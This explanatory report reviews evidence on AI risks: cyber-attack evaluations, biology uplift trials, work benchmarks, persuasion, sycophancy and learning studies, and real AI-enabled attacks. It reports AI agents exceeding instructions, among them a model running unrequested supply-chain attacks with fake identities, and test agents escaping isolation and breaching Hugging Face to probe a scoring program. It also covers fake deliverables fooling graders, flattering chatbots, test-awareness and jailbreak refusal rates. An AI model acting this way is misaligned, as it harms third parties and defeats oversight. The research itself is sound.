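- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine, when AISI had intended them to break into outward-facing machines first.

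The misconfiguration is the most problematic of these, because breaking into the network is a large part of a real attack. The models effectively started with a foothold inside, though without a password. AISI plans to fix this and to test future models from both inside and outside the network.

The goal was also narrow, since the models had to recover only one administrator's password in its stored, scrambled form. A criminal would usually want to use that access, for example to copy the company's research unnoticed or to lock staff out until the company paid.

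Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack, or at least different from one. AISI ran it without internet access, whereas a human attacker can look things up and download tools. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services. It had no real users for an attacker to deceive and no forgotten old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the network may be more secure than many live company networks.

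Diario TI says that AISI describes its findings as a floor. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results, and AISI believes that the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it has published. This is a fair reading for a network like this one. It doesn't apply to a network with the router fixed and a security team on duty, where the success rate might be much lower and could be zero. Irregular's results are a reason for caution here, because avoiding detection was the skill that improved least in its tests, and Zero Energy hardly tested it.

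AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". These statements do not necessarily conflict, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" covers a wide range of defences.

Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. But he said the result was not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. His assessment seems about right, and it is enough to justify concern for badly defended organisations now.

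Tests with safeguards disabled are more realistic for some attackers than for others. A criminal who uses the public version of GPT-6 Astra has to get past its refusals first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a persistent attacker can rephrase a request many times, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and places tighter limits on those it considers risky. These protections don't restrain someone who runs an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, and for those models a test with the safeguards off is the realistic one.

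### Knowledge of biology

Tests of biological knowledge look quite different, since researchers can't let a model practise on a dangerous virus. They mostly ask it questions.

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in April 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, about things that go wrong in virology laboratories. Virologists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Each question presents several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

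A model might do well on such questions because it has read something very similar. OpenAI tried to prevent this in TroubleshootingBench, a newer test that it described in its GPT-5 documentation in August 2025. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves, altering any that they had taken from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a mistake and asking why the experiment had failed. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores, which OpenAI uses as its yardstick for models, was only 36.4%.

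The virologists' low scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are a good reason not to equate answers with laboratory skill. These virologists can grow viruses, yet they averaged 22%, and o3 scored almost twice that without being able to do physical lab work. The test measures how well someone diagnoses a problem that another person has already noticed, photographed and described. A beginner in the lab may not notice the problem, or may describe the wrong one. Even with the right advice, the beginner needs steady hands, clean equipment and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell. The beginner also has to recognise when the advice is wrong.

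Good answers from a model remove one obstacle for beginners, who once needed a patient expert to explain a failed experiment. They can now ask a model at any hour, and it may well know more than the expert. Measuring how much this helps them requires experiments with people, and researchers have run one in a real laboratory.

AISI has since begun to study biological AI tools, specialised models that work with proteins or genes instead of ordinary text. In October 2026 it published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, withholding a dangerous tool but publishing a paper about it gives less protection than the developer intended. On the same day, AISI reported that removing selected data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo it. Both studies tested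 whether restrictions would hold. They did not measure how many people would want to get around the restrictions or could use what they obtained.

### Paid work

Two benchmarks ask whether AI can do work that people are paid for, and their answers are very far apart.

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. It has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. An agent's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's.

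When the benchmark appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5). Better models may not account for the whole increase, because these three ran with better software than the earlier agents, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it found the work satisfactory or the budget ran out. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

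Even 15.8% is only 38 acceptable results out of 240 projects, and nobody can tell in advance which 38. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If every project used the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the professionals' work was worth $600 on average. The true cost is lower because many projects finished below the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results.

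Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals set the tasks and supply the background documents, and other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

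The scoring rules are too similar to explain the gap, since both benchmarks count the cases in which the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The length of the projects does not seem to explain it either. Although agents have more chances to go wrong in a long job, the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the time a human needed went up. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and succeeded at some that would take a person hours.

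The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and the instructions contain what the model needs to know. Freelance projects often require someone to use professional software for 3D modelling or video and check the result for mistakes. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen.

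Such a fake can also fool an automated grader. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader, adjusted it to match human judgements of earlier models, and tried it on newer ones. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice theirs, although it ranked the models in the right order. A reader who sees a surprisingly high score for AI on paid work should therefore check whether people did the grading.

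So neither benchmark measures the share of work that AI can do. GDPval is better evidence about well-specified office tasks, such as a paralegal's, and the Remote Labor Index is better evidence about complete projects in visual and technical trades, such as an illustrator's. Neither includes much of what fills a working week, such as finding out what a client wants. An employer's decision to cut a job also depends on far more than whether a model can do one task as well as a person.

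### Harmful actions that nobody requested

A model that can attack a network may never do so unless a user asks. In September 2026, AISI published a test of OpenAI's models' propensity to attack unasked, examining what they do when an attack would help with their task but lies outside their instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results.

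The models had to carry out a security test in a simulation, with their cyber filters off. AISI counted how often they completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Among other things, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

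AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the test to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target that was not on the list, so ambiguous instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, an improvement on its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An attentive person answering these requests might have stopped some of the attacks, but companies use agents largely to avoid having a person in that role.

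The 29.2% partly measures ability, because it counts completed attacks, and a less capable model that attempted just as many would score lower. AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the older models, which suggests that propensity rose too, but the completion rates alone can't separate propensity from ability.

Astra would probably attack someone in fewer than 29% of its ordinary jobs. AISI used information from earlier incidents to assess the models, and a test that recreates the circumstances of a known failure should produce that failure more often than everyday use would. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block this behaviour. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentage, and it is worrying because the most capable of the three also exceeded its instructions most often.

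Models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them. According to AISI's account in Help Net Security, this is the main limitation of these results, because a model may behave better when it detects a test, or attack more freely when it detects that the target is simulated.

### From a test result to an estimate of harm

A single success refutes the claim that a model can't do something. Zero Energy refuted AISI's own prediction in this way within the year. A failure is much weaker evidence, since the same model might succeed with a larger budget or better tools. Controlled tests are therefore much better at showing that a model has an ability under stated conditions than at showing that it lacks one.

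These tests are much weaker evidence of how often harm will happen or how large it will be. Zero Energy measures one factor in annual harm, the success rate, but only for one hardened network that no security team was watching. It also gives the price of an attempt, which affects how many are made. A typical run was $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60, and money would not stop many criminals who had an unrestricted model of this quality. But the test can't show how many criminals have such a model, how many of their targets resemble Zero Energy, or what a stolen password would be worth to them. Haigh had to combine the result with what the NCSC knows about how British companies protect themselves to judge that some were probably vulnerable. The British government makes the same distinction in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), which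 describes the institute's work as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

Most of these tests also don't compare a group of people who have AI with a group who don't, which is necessary to measure marginal risk. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. The Virology Capabilities Test compares a model with experts, but the concern is how much more a beginner could do with a model than with only a search engine.

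## Randomised trials with people

Researchers call the extra help that people get from a model "uplift". Comparing people who have the model with people who don't measures uplift only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If people chose their own group, those who picked AI might be keener, better with computers or lonelier than the rest, and any of these traits could explain a difference in results. In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to have AI or not. If the groups are large, this roughly balances their traits, including those nobody thought to measure, so a difference too big to be a fluke can be attributed to the AI.

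Randomised trials with people are slow and expensive. The largest trial in biology took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one researcher's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The settings are also artificial, because the participants are volunteers, the researchers choose their tasks, and most trials end within weeks. Trials in biology also have to use harmless viruses.

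### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and any large language model (LLM) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

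Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

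Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI helped. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would succeed. They calculate that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

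The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 20% of beginners complete with the internet alone, the share with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. Because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling, the trial neither shows uplift nor rules out uplift large enough to matter.

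The interval makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for these models and these beginners. This is useful to know because forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in some future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. In a survey that Hong and colleagues cite, experts and people with a record of accurate predictions had also expected much more of the 2025 models, guessing that 27% of the AI group would finish.

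The smaller measures mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% of participants managed to keep cells alive, against 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Help with growing cells is a benefit as well as a risk, since it is an everyday skill in medical research. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell during the trial while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

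### Bad hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn only by doing. If so, better models might not help beginners much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces before assembling them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, which suggests that most failed at the bench. But many of the 56 also requested wrong pieces, and the notebooks show that only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench is 41% rather than 21%.

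Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but it isn't evidence that beginners using current models would succeed. Some of those who used the wrong pieces might have failed at the lab work anyway, and those who chose correctly may have been more careful workers.

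Uplift is already clear on tasks that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often did better still without a novice involved, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. AISI similarly found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

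There is much less evidence about physical work with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, still cites the trial by Hong and colleagues for the effect on laboratory tasks. The laboratory trials before Hong's had only eight and ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

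The AI developer Reflection published a trial of its new model, Beam, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, and assessors checked their plans for 14 features that a working procedure would need. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but it also says that the sample was small, the result was not statistically significant and one participant was a significant outlier. A trial with these limits can't support so firm a conclusion. It also can't show how much either model adds to a web search, because it compared the models with each other. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

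### Persuasion against experts

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which funded the project.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, assigned at random, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. To give the human persuaders a strong chance of winning, Hackenburg and colleagues held a tournament with 1,154 entrants, recruited debaters who included four world champions, let the debaters choose the topics, and offered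 prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. They still lost by about 4 points. The AI tied with them only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Normally it answered almost instantly, in messages of nearly 300 words against a debater's 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under those limits.

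The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. This is troubling because it leaves accuracy up to whoever builds or instructs the AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. So the AI's advantage isn't limited to answers on a questionnaire, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than changing a vote. The same ability can also do good. Participants enjoyed talking to the AI more and felt they learned more from it, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might help small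 charities compete with rich ones.

### How long it lasts, and who listens

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. It is still surprising that a 1.9-point shift from a single short chat lasted this long, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

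Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to talk, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. A political campaign has to find people who will spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about policy. If one in a hundred of the voters it contacts will do so, a shift of 13 points among them is only 0.13 points across everyone contacted, and ten months later it might be 0.02. People who would refuse such a conversation may also respond differently to it, and researchers can't measure that difference by studying volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that the number of people a campaign reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

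These limits are less reassuring when the persuader is a fraudster or the company behind a popular chatbot. A fraudster needs to persuade only the few people who reply, and only for an hour rather than ten months. The company already has an audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The experiments didn't test fraud or a chatbot that people had chosen for themselves, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to either.

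### Loneliness

Trials of chatbots and wellbeing are harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about anything they liked, set personal topics or set impersonal ones. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

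These assigned differences had very small effects. At the end, people who used the expressive voice were about 0.03 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, and were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Personal topics made people about 0.03 points lonelier than free conversation did, but also slightly less dependent. These comparisons are not purely random, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time each person spent chatting, which the voice affected. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Adjusting for something that the treatment changed can reintroduce the differences between groups that random assignment was meant to remove.

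The more alarming finding is only a correlation, because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot for longer. Those who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. Heavy use may have made them lonely, growing loneliness may have made them use it more, or something else, such as the end of a relationship, may have caused both. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but can't account for what happened to them during the month.

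Average loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks, as did time spent with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the season could have caused these changes, as Fang and colleagues point out. A week-long trial in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) shows why a control group matters. Participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness fell in the control group too. The chatbot users were still less lonely than the control group on most days, so chatbots probably offer some short-term comfort. A week is too short to show whether the comfort lasts or whether people come to rely on it.

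Trials of this size also can't detect rare harms. If none of 981 participants came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would be a very large number of people if a product had hundreds of millions of users. Investigating whether chatbots contributed to the deaths people have linked to them therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

### Flattering answers

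Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also gave the models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

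The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. After eight rounds of conversation, those who used the flattering one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the experiment with the imaginary conflict were two to three times as large.

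Participants thought the flattering chatbot's answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery, and training a model on users' ratings can increase it without anyone intending to. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the effect arises partly because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

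This is good evidence that flattery changes what people intend to do, at least for a while. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the conversation and did not check who later apologised. They compared two chatbots, so the results show that a more candid chatbot would leave people more willing to make up, but not whether a flattering chatbot is worse than a friend who always takes your side.

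### Practising mathematics with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics lessons at a high school. Some practised with a tool much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with an AI tutor whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and others without AI.

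*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than pupils without AI, and pupils with the tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were working extremely well. Pupils who used the tutor did 127% better in practice, but they showed no comparable gain once they worked alone.

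Both tools used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which could make them better tutors but also makes copying their answers more tempting. The trial can't show which effect is larger. FutureEd, which covers education research, describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that pupils use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. FutureEd cautions that the paper has not been peer reviewed and doesn't settle how much harm AI is doing.

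### What the trials compared AI with

How much each trial shows about marginal risk depends on its comparison group.

| Area | Comparison | Result of random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | The internet alone | No clear difference, but too few successes to exclude a doubling |
| Persuasion | Skilled humans, and a neutral chat | A clear advantage for AI, most of which fades within months |
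| Loneliness | Other versions of the same chatbot | Very small differences between versions |
| Flattery | A more candid chatbot | A clear effect on judgement and intentions, measured immediately |
| Learning | No AI | Harm from an ordinary chatbot, little or none from a protective tutor |

The biology trial made the right comparison for measuring marginal risk but was too small to answer the question. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants, but to estimate AI's effect on society they would also need to know what it replaces. An AI that replaces a dishonest human campaigner may do no extra harm, while the whole effect is additional if an AI reaches people nobody would otherwise have contacted.

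The harm from flattery and the harm to learning both depend on how the developer designs the product. They are easier to prevent than a criminal's misuse of an open-weight model, because the developer controls the product and the trials have already tested a safer version. But users may not want it. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them, and pupils may well prefer one that gives them their homework answers. Design matters for persuasion too, since slowing the AI to human speed removed its advantage over the debaters, but a campaign paying for persuasion has no reason to slow it down.

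## Recorded misuse and accidents

Case reports are accounts of single events by victims, police, companies or courts. They can record the harm from an actual fraud or hack, such as money taken from a victim's bank account or an office losing the use of its computers. Randomised trials measure AI's average effect on volunteers and can't capture these harms.

A single well-documented case proves that a harm can happen, because every step from capability to damage must have taken place. It doesn't show how often the harm happens, since nobody knows how many similar victims kept quiet or how many attempts failed. It also doesn't show that the attacker needed AI, since other tools might have worked. Many public reports establish only that someone probably used AI, not what the AI did or how the attack would have gone without it.

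### An espionage campaign and the doubts about it

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes works for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation.

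Outside researchers soon raised doubts. Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that security teams normally use to check a report and look for the same intruders. It also gave little detail on how it calculated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Even an accurate percentage would be hard to interpret, because one human decision about whom to attack may matter more than a thousand automated scans. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its account of the attack's speed. It had first reported thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

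Anthropic itself gave some reasons for caution. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. They also relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic has since written that the campaign stood out for the software around the model, which linked the stages of an attack, rather than for the number of techniques.

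Anthropic could read what the attackers asked Claude to do, so its account is good evidence that they used Claude. It was less able to see what happened inside the victims' networks, and it sells the product whose power it was describing. The campaign is decent evidence that a capable group could hand much of an intrusion to an AI agent in 2025, but the 80 to 90% figure deserves less trust. *The agentic shift*, an analysis by the consultancy Control Risks, cites an earlier case from Anthropic in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations for extortion. It adds that attackers still have trouble fully automating an operation.

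### The attack on Britain's welfare department

A year later the victims included governments. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an attack on Thursday 26 November 2026 and took down several online services as a precaution. They included Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people were receiving in August. According to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*, the platform returned the following Wednesday, but new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that those two platforms came back a week after the attack.

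Pensions and benefits kept arriving throughout. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* says there is no evidence so far of customer data loss, and that restoring services too quickly could create a bigger risk. So the known damage is the loss of services for about a week, longer for some, plus the cost of the response. The department switched the services off itself, so the outage partly reflects its caution and doesn't show how far the attackers got.

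Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". Later in the same answer he said the government was confirming it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham's office kept to the weaker wording that day. The government has not named a suspect, said which agency made the assessment, or explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

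Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary attack programs are fast too. The "nature" of the activity might be much stronger evidence, but the government hasn't described it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns that the assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Ministers may well be right that the attackers used AI, but we don't know what the attackers could have done without it.

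### Canada, Brussels and the Korean banks

Canadian officials were similarly cautious about a breach they discovered on 25 November. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) says that unauthorised activity on government networks "appears" to be the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools. The intruders reached the system that exporters use to apply for permits, many of which are for military goods. The Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026) reports that the breach affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations, and that officials haven't explained why they think AI was involved.

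Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. Staff lost access for days to the system for their salary information and leave, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The Commission at first found no breach of data affecting its staff as a whole. It later discovered that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its training website, according to Kovacs (2026), *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*.

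An EU official told Politico that the tool was ARTEX. Its developers made it for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its network and report the weaknesses. South Korean officials believe that hackers used ARTEX on at least seven banks and other financial institutions, exposing the personal data of at least 68,000 people. President Lee Jae Myung said that it was now possible to hack with AI "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

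The hackers got into the banks through websites for loan agents, however. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, describes the apparent failures as basic security lapses of a kind that American regulators repeatedly cite. A competent human could probably have got in the same way, but it is unclear whether one would have bothered to try seven institutions in quick succession.

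### Faster, cheaper attacks on old weaknesses

In November 2026 the NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks used frameworks that let a model operate conventional hacking tools, read the results and adjust its next attempt. Some caused downtime or gave intruders a foothold. But none of the weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. IBTimes UK summarised the finding as a change in speed, persistence and cost.

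Attackers do not need a frontier developer's permission for this. The NCSC found them using cheap open-weight models or buying access to other models from illegal resellers, according to the Brazilian news report *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (Folha de Pernambuco, 2026). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned about ARTEX on 13 November. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). The original copy of ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 8 October, but other copies still circulate.

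An old weakness can become much more dangerous when searching for it takes less work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a gang working by hand attacks 10 organisations a week and gets into one in ten, which gives it one victim a week. An agent that gets into only one in a hundred but attacks 500 a week will have five victims, even though none of its attacks is cleverer than the gang's. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would expand existing threats in this way.

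Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly says that AI has not invented new ways to attack. In a speech quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026), he blamed weaknesses "tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and use at great scale. Familiar remedies, such as installing updates and closing forgotten accounts, still work, but many organisations can't apply them quickly. As Martin reports, the British government admitted in January that it could not secure all its own organisations against known vulnerabilities by 2030.

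The NCSC's finding therefore supports strong concern about badly maintained networks, and much less concern about attacks that nobody knows how to stop. The finding might need revising soon, because it covers what criminals had done by November with the models they could get, and AISI's simulated attacks showed that newer models could find unfamiliar attack routes on their own.

### Agents that went beyond their task

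All these attackers meant to do harm, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been told to. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and other AI software. OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber ability when they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August report.

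METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Other tests have affected real systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

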